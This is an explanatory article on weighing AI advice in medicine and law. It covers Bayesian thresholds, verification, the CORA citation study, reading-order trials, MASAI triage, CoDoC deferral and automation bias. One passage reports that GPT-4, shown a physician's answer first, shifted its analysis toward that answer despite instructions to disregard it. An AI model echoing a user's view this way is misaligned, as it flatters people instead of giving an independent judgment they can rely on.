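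*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people treat overlapping evidence as independent. In the model, AI advice helps a doctor only if the new information in it outweighs the damage from double-counting. With little overlap, even an imperfect doctor benefits. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the doctor's decisions worse, and the doctor would be better off not seeing its advice until the AI improves. With a lot of overlap, it is always better for either the doctor or the AI to decide alone. The model assumes that people never learn to stop double-counting, and it doesn't show how much overlap there is in real clinics. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that real radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information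 and also gave it too little weight.

Different kinds of evidence can be much stronger together than separately. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease for which the doctor's bedside observations and the AI's comparison with past patients together justify treatment, though neither does alone. The same is true in the invented example if the threshold for treatment is a 50% probability of disease. A positive from the AI alone gives a probability of 32%, and a positive from the clinician alone gives 30%, but independent positives from both give 79%.

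### Verification as a third option

A professional who disagrees with an AI doesn't have to choose a side straight away. Verifying the output is worth its cost when:

chance of catching an error × loss avoided > cost of the check

The chance that a check catches an error is the chance that there is one multiplied by the chance that the check would reveal it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that at least one of the eleven citations in a legal memo is invented or misdescribed. Suppose also that reading the judgments would reveal the problem nine times in ten, and that filing the memo uncorrected would cost $30,000 in sanctions and repeated work. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.9 × $30,000, or $1,350, which is more than the $600 cost of two hours of reading at $300 an hour. If the lawyer has noticed that one of the case names looks odd, the chance of an error is higher and the check is worth more.

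A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. In the medical example, the probability after the disagreement is 9.5% and the treatment threshold is 20%. If a positive result on a further test has a likelihood ratio below about 2.4, it can't raise the probability to 20%, so the test is no use for deciding on treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the general case. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. Testing is best between the two. Both thresholds depend on the test's accuracy and risk, as well as on the treatment.

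Disagreements also take time to settle. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) points out that advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts the expert, which is also when the expert has to stop and work out who is right. The paper notes that having two radiologists read each scan improves accuracy, but American hospitals have not widely adopted it because of the cost. It therefore proposes AI tools that withhold advice when the benefit probably wouldn't justify the effort of settling a disagreement. This makes sense where errors have minor consequences, but a radiologist would need to know that the absence of advice doesn't mean the scan is clear.

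### The broken-leg case

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, however good its record, because its inputs did not include the broken leg.

The broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it is reliable information, since a leg in plaster is hard to mistake, and the formula didn't include it. A hunch may not be reliable. If a client phones to say that the parties amended the contract, the lawyer has a broken-leg reason to reject an AI memo, at least if the client can produce the amendment. A lawyer who rejects the memo because the argument "feels wrong" may be right too, but should treat the feeling as a reason to check.

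The fact also has to be strong enough to outweigh the AI's accuracy. If an AI is right in 90% of similar cases, the odds are 9 to 1 in its favour. When both kinds of error are equally bad, a private fact justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as common in cases where the AI is wrong as in cases where it is right. A broken leg easily passes that test, but the impression that a patient "doesn't look ill" probably doesn't.

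Campagner and colleagues describe broken-leg cases as relatively uncommon. They can occur even when an algorithm is better than the clinician at both detecting a disease and ruling it out, so the clinician's information can still be useful. But a clinician who sees a broken-leg case in every third patient is probably wrong about most of them.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) gives a harder, hypothetical case. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding in the gut has a small clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr. Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient is worried about bleeding after past experience with the drugs.

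The bleeding history may justify an override if the AI system didn't take it into account. If it did, Dr. Parker would be counting the history twice. How well the patient looks may be new information, which could lower the probability that the clot will do harm. The patient's worry raises H, the harm of treating needlessly, and so raises the threshold for treatment, without making the clot any less dangerous. Dr. Parker could therefore fully accept the AI's estimate of the risk and still be right not to follow its recommendation.

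### The CORA study

In most disagreements, the professional doesn't know of a decisive fact that the AI has missed, so they need some other sign of whether the AI is right in this case. Overall accuracy isn't enough. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule for combining two opinions generally can't be more accurate than the better of the two parties if it considers only how accurate each is overall. One possible sign is whether the AI's sources support its answer.

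*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook, answers from what it finds, and shows the passages it used. CORA uses Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, nearly all past their residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. For each question, the physician chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each citation supported that answer, and then kept or changed the original choice.

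The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, while 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. They abandoned 17 of the 23 right answers after CORA gave wrong advice, and the other six even though CORA had given the same answer.

Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only CORA was right (RAIR) and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right (RSR). Both rates varied sharply with how the physicians viewed the citations.

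| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer against CORA's wrong one (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were right to give the citations some weight. CORA was correct on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. Checking a citation easily exposes an invented source, but it may reassure a doctor when the source is real and relevant.

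The harmful half of this result is based on only 48 decisions, and the plausible range for the 34.8% is 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't vary the citations at random. Physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a citation supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

The study's counts also show how other ways of using CORA would have scored. The first two rows below give the observed results, and the other three are calculated from the counts for strategies that Chanda and colleagues did not test.

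| Strategy | Correct answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians unaided | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| Follow CORA only when a citation seemed supportive, otherwise keep own answer | 619 | 84.1% |
| Always follow CORA | 644 | 87.5% |
| Choose perfectly between the two answers | 692 | 94.0% |

The physicians did worse than if they had always followed CORA. Deciding strictly by the citations would have helped them a little, but they would still have been less accurate than CORA. Where no citation seemed supportive and only one side was right, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. A missing or irrelevant citation made CORA's answer less likely to be right, but it was still at least as likely to be right as the physician's. To match CORA's accuracy if nothing else had changed, the physicians would have needed to switch to its answer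 in about 85% of the cases where only CORA was right, instead of 64%.

Picking the correct answer whenever either the physicians or CORA had it would have added 48 correct answers to CORA's total, so the physicians knew some things that CORA got wrong. But there was no reliable way to identify those 48 cases from the physicians' own judgment or from the citations.

These results don't show that a dermatology clinic should always follow CORA. The questions came mostly from public collections of multiple-choice exam questions, each with one correct answer, and some may have been in Llama-4's training data. The researchers used only the 45.5% of questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient. The physicians had no patient to examine, so they had no chance of finding a broken leg. They were also told not to consult books or colleagues.

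CORA did much worse on a different test, which asked open-ended questions based on case reports published after the models' training. Its accuracy was 62.2% with Llama-4 and 80.5% with GPT-5, a stronger model. Physicians would probably have found these questions harder too, because the cases were unusual and there were no answer options. But if CORA's accuracy fell further than theirs, always following it could become the worst strategy in the table.

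### Defer, overrule or ask another doctor

Ethicists have proposed simpler rules for disagreements between doctors and AI, and Pozzi and colleagues sort them into three positions.

One position is that the doctor should side with whichever party is more accurate. Pozzi and colleagues attribute a strong version to Bjerring and Busch, who argue that a doctor who wants to believe what is most likely true should adopt a superior AI's verdict. Bjerring and Busch also worry that this would undermine patient-centred care. Grote and Berens argue more mildly that deferring can be reasonable even when the doctor and the AI are equally confident, because the AI probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that research often exaggerates how accurate medical AI is, and that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment.

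The calculation favours deferring to the AI when it is more accurate on that kind of case, the doctor has no reliable information that it lacked, and no practical check would settle the disagreement. The CORA questions were like this. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 cases where exactly one side was right. Even then, deferring on the diagnosis doesn't mean accepting the treatment, because that decision depends on the patient's own threshold.

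Another position is that people should be able to overrule an AI, especially when they can't verify its output. Pozzi and colleagues find versions of it in the EU's AI Act and in guidance from the World Health Organization. Their main objection is that such documents don't specify when overruling is right. They also cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a roller coaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system.

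An output can be right even if no one can verify it. In the invented example, a flag from the AI puts the probability of disease at 32% whether or not anyone can explain the flag. Overruling the AI makes sense when acting on its output would be risky and the combined probability is below the threshold, as with the treatment at 9.5%. It also makes sense when the output fails a check that it should pass if correct. If a lawyer searches a complete database for a cited judgment and can't find it, that is strong evidence that the judgment doesn't exist.

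In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a *rule of disagreement*, under which an AI diagnosis that contradicts the physician's "shall count as disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". If the AI confirms the diagnosis, the physician can go ahead. Their main argument is that two doctors who disagree can explain themselves, and one may persuade the other, whereas an AI can't take part in that exchange in the same way or take responsibility for a mistake. They compare the AI to a trusted colleague who gives a contrary opinion and dies before anyone can discuss it. They think the physician shouldn't simply adopt that opinion, however good the colleague's record.

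Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of AI's speed, and they make an exception for places without enough doctors. The rule also depends on the physician forming a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, they warn that a physician who sees the answer first could work backwards to a matching diagnosis, leaving no disagreement to trigger the rule.

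Pozzi and colleagues object that a patient with a clot in the lung may not be able to wait, and that the other doctor may suggest yet another treatment. Replying to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand argue that agreeing with the AI should need as much justification as disagreeing with it, since the doctor and the AI may both be wrong.

The invented example partly supports the rule of disagreement. Suppose the AI flags a patient, the clinician doesn't, and a second clinician of the same ability gives an independent opinion. If that opinion is positive, the probability rises from 9.5% to 46%, and treatment becomes worthwhile. If it is negative, the probability falls to 2.3%, which is still just high enough to justify the further test. A second opinion is therefore most useful when the test is slow, dangerous or unavailable. If a quick and safe test exists, the patient should have it without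 waiting for a second opinion.

The example also shows when Jongsma and Sand are right. If the AI and the first clinician make independent errors and both find the disease, a further independent opinion that finds no disease would lower the probability of disease only from 79% to 46%, so treatment would still go ahead. But if the AI repeats half of the clinician's false alarms, as in the scar example, the same opinion would lower the probability from 43% to 14%, and the patient should not have the treatment. A hospital that knows its doctors and its AI tend to make the same mistakes should seek further opinions on some of the cases where they agree.

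The second clinician may make the same mistakes, having trained on the same kinds of scan. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of people learning from AI in cancer diagnosis, measures this by calculating how accurate a majority vote of three readers would be if their errors were unrelated, then subtracting the vote's actual accuracy. If three readers are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were unrelated, but only 80% if they always made the same errors.

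Pozzi and colleagues reject a single procedure for all disagreements and would have doctors first ask what the disagreement is about. Dr. Parker and the AI might differ over the evidence, how much weight to give it, or which risks matter most. She might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed. Their advice is good for treatment decisions with several options, but it gives little help to a radiologist deciding whether to recall a patient. A threshold and a table of local results are more useful for such yes-or-no decisions.

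By contrast, a lawyer who disagrees with an AI's memo on a contested legal question has no likelihood ratios to multiply, because nobody can measure how reliably an AI identifies the better of two arguable readings of a statute. Kempt and Nagel's emphasis on exchanging reasons fits this situation better than the calculation does. The lawyer can read the authorities on both sides and ask a colleague to argue for the memo's conclusion.

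## Choosing who reads first and which cases a human sees

How a hospital arranges the work affects whether a clinician and an AI form separate opinions. A doctor who reads the AI's answer before looking at the scan, for example, may never form their own. The main arrangements lead to different errors and take different amounts of time.

| Arrangement | Steps | Error it invites | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
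| AI first | The clinician sees the AI's answer, then decides | Following a wrong answer, or missing what the AI missed | Usually the least for a full assessment |
| Clinician first | The clinician commits to an answer, sees the AI's, then keeps or revises it | Sticking to a wrong first answer | An unaided assessment, plus reading the AI's answer |
| Parallel opinions | Both answer separately, then someone compares the answers | Trusting an agreement when both made the same mistake | An unaided assessment, plus settling disagreements |
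| AI as one of two readers | The AI replaces one of two clinicians, and clinicians settle disagreements | Dismissing a correct AI flag when settling a disagreement | One reading fewer per case, but often more disagreements |
| Triage | The AI's score determines how many clinicians look at the case | Giving too little attention to a sick patient with a low score | Much less if most cases are low risk |

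Lawyers can use the same arrangements. A lawyer who lists the controlling cases before opening an AI memo follows the clinician-first order, but does some of the research twice. But the trials of these arrangements were in medicine, mostly in breast screening.

Parallel opinions can add work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This gave the radiologists a second chance to find cancers they had both missed, and the method did better than conventional reading. But two radiologists still had to read every mammogram, and there were more cases to discuss at the meetings.

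### AI first or clinician first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two arrangements. The researchers randomly assigned 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, the same ones used in Goh and colleagues' GPT-4 trial. The AI was again GPT-4, but this time the researchers instructed it to compare its reasoning with the physician's and criticise both.

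In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into the AI and read its suggestions before answering. In the AI-second group, physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google. They then pasted in the case and their answer, read the AI's response, and kept or revised their answer.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% | not reported separately |
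| AI as second opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI as first opinion | 85% | 631 seconds |

AI alone had a median score of about 90% and an average of 87%, which was not reliably different from either group's score.

The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from about 2 points in favour of AI second to 8 in favour of AI first. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. The plausible range for that lead was 1 to 16 points, so AI first probably helped there, but how much is very uncertain.

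The trial had no separate group working without AI. The 75% and 82% both come from the AI-second group, before and after they saw the AI's opinion, and these physicians had spent longer on each case by the end. Seeing the AI's opinion also made some answers worse, with scores for the diagnosis and next steps rising in 52 cases and falling in 12.

When the AI received the physician's answer first, its analysis shifted towards that answer, despite instructions to disregard it. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases after the trial, half from the AI-first group and half from the AI-second group. The AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. The sample is small, and 3% seems oddly low for physicians who had just read the AI's list, so the true gap may be narrower.

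An AI that repeats the physician's diagnosis is of little use as a second opinion. A hospital can prevent this by giving the AI only the facts of the case and saving its answer before showing the AI the physician's.

### Cognitive forcing

*Cognitive forcing* means making people think a case through before they can rely on a prompt. With AI, it usually means requiring them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as in Everett and colleagues' AI-second group. The clinician then has to look at the whole case, including anything the AI might have missed. The hospital also has a record of both original answers, which it needs to calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

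The AI-second group took 57 seconds longer per case on average, though that difference could be chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was unlikely to be chance. At 92 extra seconds per case, a doctor with 20 such cases a day would spend about half an hour more on them.

Answering first may also make people reluctant to switch to better advice. Physicians in the CORA study answered first and often failed to switch, but no group saw CORA's answer first, so the study can't show how much of this reluctance came from having already committed to an answer. Everett and colleagues tested both orders, and their results give no sign that answering first improved the final decision.

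However, their AI was considerably better than the physicians at these cases, so physicians influenced by it usually moved towards a better answer. Cognitive forcing makes more sense when the clinician is at least as accurate as the AI, or has information the AI lacks, than for routine questions on which the AI is clearly better.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI with radiologists as the first reader of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader marked each scan, and a second radiologist saw the marks and made the final decision. Alone, the AI was the weaker reader, right on 74% of breasts compared with about 85% for the first radiologists. The final decision was right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

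The second radiologists had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI rather than a person. They also made better decisions when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI. But the AI raised so many false alarms that their extra scepticism couldn't make up for them.

When the first reader missed a cancer, the second usually missed it too, whoever had read first. The second reader found the cancer in only 20 of 52 such readings. That share might be lower in real screening, where cancer is much rarer. More than a third of the women in the study had cancer, which gave the radiologists reason to stay alert.

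### AI as one of two readers

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, so replacing one of them with AI looks like an easy way to save labor. According to AuntMinnie, the ScreenTrustCAD researchers found that AI with one radiologist was on par with two radiologists and raised fewer false alarms. O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, describes research on 175,000 women in Britain's National Health Service in which AI detected more cancers than human readers did. In one part of the research, AI cut reading time by almost a third.

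Settling disagreements takes up some of the time AI saves. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that in the NHS research, an AI and a radiologist needed a third expert to decide more often than two radiologists did.

Even halving the readings may free few radiologists. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found that radiologists in Norway took a median of 25 seconds to read a mammogram. They calculated that, at a full minute per reading, screen reading took up 9% of radiologists' total work at Norwegian breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore save 4.5%, equivalent to 3.3 full-time radiologists nationwide. Following up a recalled woman takes about an hour, so if AI raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra follow-up would need 4.6 full-time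 radiologists, more than the 3.3 saved.

England is about to test AI in breast cancer screening on a larger scale, in a trial that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that the AI tool won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

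### Triage in the MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on triage comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans fell at each level.
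2. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scoring 8 to 10, they read the image without the AI's marks and then with them.
4. They had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the top 1% of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment.

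*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final accuracy results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of cancers found and the workload.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
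| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, because about nine scans in ten had one reader instead of two. This figure doesn't measure time saved, and the scans that still got two readers probably took longer to read.

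*Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a screen found nothing, either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening led to over 20% more of them than double reading. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the plausible range, from 35% lower to 18% higher, stayed within that limit. This is good evidence against a large increase, but it doesn't establish a decrease.

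The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers. The rates above imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other. The AI-supported group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that would have surfaced after the two years, and finding those early could help. Others may be *overdiagnosed*, meaning they would never have caused harm. The extra detections included small invasive cancers and cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts. Follow-up over more screening rounds would help show how many of these detections mattered.

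MASAI compared a package of AI triage, visible scores and marks on suspicious areas against two radiologists working without AI. It is strong evidence that the package can replace standard double reading in a programme like Sweden's. The trial can't separate the benefits of the triage and the marks, and it didn't compare triage with using the AI as an ordinary second reader. At least one radiologist read every scan, so it also didn't test AI alone, which is the comparison at issue in the dispute over removing human review. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, adds that the trial used one make of mammography machine, one AI product and one round of screening.

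A low score could lead a radiologist who is reading a scan alone to look less carefully. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, so roughly one in ten would be on a scan that only one radiologist reads. The good overall results suggest that radiologists didn't miss many of these cancers, but the trial had no group in which a single radiologist read scans without knowing the score.

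Triage can also give patients more attention than usual. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women whose mammograms looked normal but whom AI rated as high risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than those who didn't. Using AI this way takes more staff and scanner time, but it adds a check after the usual process has found nothing.

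### Rules that send each case to the AI or a clinician

In MASAI, a person looked at every scan. *Automated deferral* goes further by letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the rest to a clinician. In *learning to defer*, a computer works out the rule from past cases. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, give a general version of the objective. In its simplest form, the rule should make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

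(1 − r) × L(AI) + r × [L(clinician) + c]

Here r is 0 if the AI decides the case and 1 if the clinician does. L is the loss from a wrong decision, and c is the cost of the clinician's time, measured in the same units. The best rule sends a case to the clinician when:

expected L(clinician) + c < expected L(AI)

In an invented example, each error has a loss of 1 and each reading has a loss, c, of 0.02, so a hospital would accept up to 50 more readings to avoid one error. Past cases show how often the AI and the human are each wrong at different AI scores.

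| AI's score | Cases | AI wrong | Clinician wrong | Clinician wrong, plus c | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 1% | 4% | 6% | AI |
| Middle | 300 | 20% | 10% | 12% | Clinician |
| High | 100 | 8% | 7% | 9% | AI |

In these 1,000 cases, the AI alone would make 74 errors and the clinician alone 61. The rule makes 44 and needs the clinician to read only 300 cases. Clinicians are slightly more accurate than the AI on high-scoring cases, but not by enough to justify their time. If a staff shortage raised c to 0.12, the AI should decide the middle cases too.

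CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns a rule of this kind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, trained it on the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each of a set of past cases. CoDoC estimates the scores at which the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right. It maximises a weighted combination of sensitivity and specificity, and the hospital can choose the weights. It works without altering the diagnostic AI, so a hospital could use it with a tool it has bought.

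The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. If the usual two readers had read only the cases CoDoC deferred, the programme would have recalled 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48 while detecting as many cancers. Radiologists would have averaged 0.7 readings per case instead of 2.1. These figures are calculated from old records, and radiologists may read differently when they know they are seeing only the cases that were hard for the AI.

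CoDoC was less successful with chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. It improved three of five commercial AI tools but not the two most accurate. Even a more flexible rule trained on the test answers barely improved on those two, because there was no range of scores in which handing cases to radiologists would have helped much. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before setting up a deferral system.

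A simpler method is to send clinicians the cases on which the AI is least certain. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past mammograms. The AI estimated both the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. When it was certain, its decision stood, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers used half of the mammograms to set the cut-offs and the other half to test them.

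The AI was certain about 38% of the scans. The method would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 6.7 under ordinary double reading, and would have recalled almost the same number of women. The AI was better at telling cancers from healthy breasts when it was certain. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 on those scans and 0.87 on the others.

The AI still missed one cancer in a scan it had classed as certain. It would also have made about a fifth of the recall decisions without a radiologist, though most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, suggested that radiologists could review the AI's recalls as well as the uncertain scans.

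Unlike CoDoC, this method doesn't account for how well clinicians do on the cases they receive. If a blurred scan leaves both the AI and the radiologists unsure, sending it to the radiologists takes time and gains little. But uncertainty is easier to use, because the hospital doesn't need a large record of its clinicians' opinions.

Clinicians' accuracy can also depend on what they see with a case. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people could do better when told that the AI had deferred a case but not shown its prediction. A rule for assigning cases based on clinicians' unaided readings may therefore give worse results if the software starts showing them the AI's score.

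### When the patients change

A deferral rule is based on error rates from past patients, so it can fail when new patients differ. Suppose the hospital in the invented example starts to see many patients with an unusual form of the disease, which the AI scores low but clinicians recognise. The AI's error rate on low-scoring cases rises from 1% to 8%, while the clinicians' stays at 4%. The rule still leaves the 600 low-scoring cases to the AI, which now gets 48 of them wrong. Total errors rise from 44 to 86, more than the 61 that clinicians would make if they read every case.

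A change in the mix of cases can leave clinicians with too much to read, even if the error rates at each score stay the same. If the number of middle-scoring cases doubles from 300 to 600, the rule still correctly sends them to clinicians, who then have twice as many to read.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with an AI that became less accurate on mammograms from a new group of American women. They adjusted the deferral rule using local cases, including 139 with cancer. With the adjusted rule, CoDoC could detect more cancers than the radiologists alone at a similar specificity, or raise fewer false alarms at a similar sensitivity, with less than half the human readings. Local adjustment can therefore compensate for an AI's loss of accuracy, but it requires local cases with confirmed diagnoses, and a hospital that installs another hospital's rule unchanged does not get this protection.

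Staff may not notice the failure for years, because no clinician sees the cases that the AI decides alone, and a missed cancer may be discovered only when the patient develops symptoms. Clinicians would find many problems sooner if they read a random sample of those cases without seeing the AI's answers. In the invented example, a sample of 100 low-scoring cases would contain about eight AI errors after the change, compared with one before.

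## Avoiding the acceptance of wrong advice

When clinicians see the AI's answers, their review improves accuracy only if they catch some of the wrong ones. Doctors and lawyers often accept wrong answers because they start from what the AI said, stop looking too soon, feel surer than the evidence warrants, or run out of time. Few decide to trust an AI blindly.

### How wrong advice gets accepted

*Anchoring* means giving too much weight to the first answer one sees. A suggested diagnosis changes the doctor's task from finding out what is wrong to judging whether the suggestion fits, and many wrong diagnoses fit fairly well. The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* describes a study of X-ray reading in which physicians who received an AI diagnosis tested it instead of searching for original evidence. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that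 physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view, especially if it came with an LLM-written explanation. One sign of anchoring is a doctor's list of possible diagnoses that contains only the AI's suggestions, or a lawyer's brief that raises the same issues as the AI memo in the same order.

People also search less when the software has flagged nothing. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, calls poor monitoring of automated systems *automation complacency* and says it is a particular problem with very reliable systems. If the AI almost never makes a mistake, clinicians may stop looking for one, so a more accurate tool can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, tells radiologists to watch for faster reading as a sign, because they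 can feel tiredness but not automation bias. In legal work, the sign is that a lawyer opens every case the memo cites but doesn't search for any others.

Fluent text can make a doctor more confident than the evidence warrants, because an LLM can write up a wrong diagnosis as smoothly as a right one, with the patient's symptoms arranged to support it. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap", though *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the effect of fluent text on automation bias as plausible but not directly tested. There is better evidence that AI can change people's confidence without changing their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their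 own first judgment. A doctor who feels surer but can't name a new finding is showing the warning sign.

Time pressure makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, because accepting an answer is quicker than checking it. AHRQ points out that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' workload, and that clinicians may achieve that reduction by reviewing its output less carefully. A department can check whether clinicians accept AI advice more often when many cases are waiting or a shift is nearly over.

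### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026 (preprint: *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*), Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors with AI training still follow wrong advice from AI. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary resources and ChatGPT-4o recommendations they could ignore. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the others, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

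| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw difference is one average minus the other. The adjusted difference comes from the researchers' statistical model, and the preprint gives a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the reasoning score.

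These averages cover all six cases, though only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 23 raw points in the three cases that contained them. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* by Akhtar and colleagues (2025), shows that graders gave points for the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the leading diagnosis and the next steps, so a physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis could lose points on all of them.

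Flawed advice would lower average scores much less if the tool were rarely wrong. If an AI gave flawed advice in 5% of cases and scores fell by 23 points in those cases, the overall average would fall by just over 1 point. But clinicians may be less alert to rare errors, so each one could do more damage than in the trial.

The physicians in the trial did not reliably catch serious errors, even after 20 hours of training. The training may still have helped. Every participant had it, so the trial had no comparison with untrained physicians, who might have done worse.

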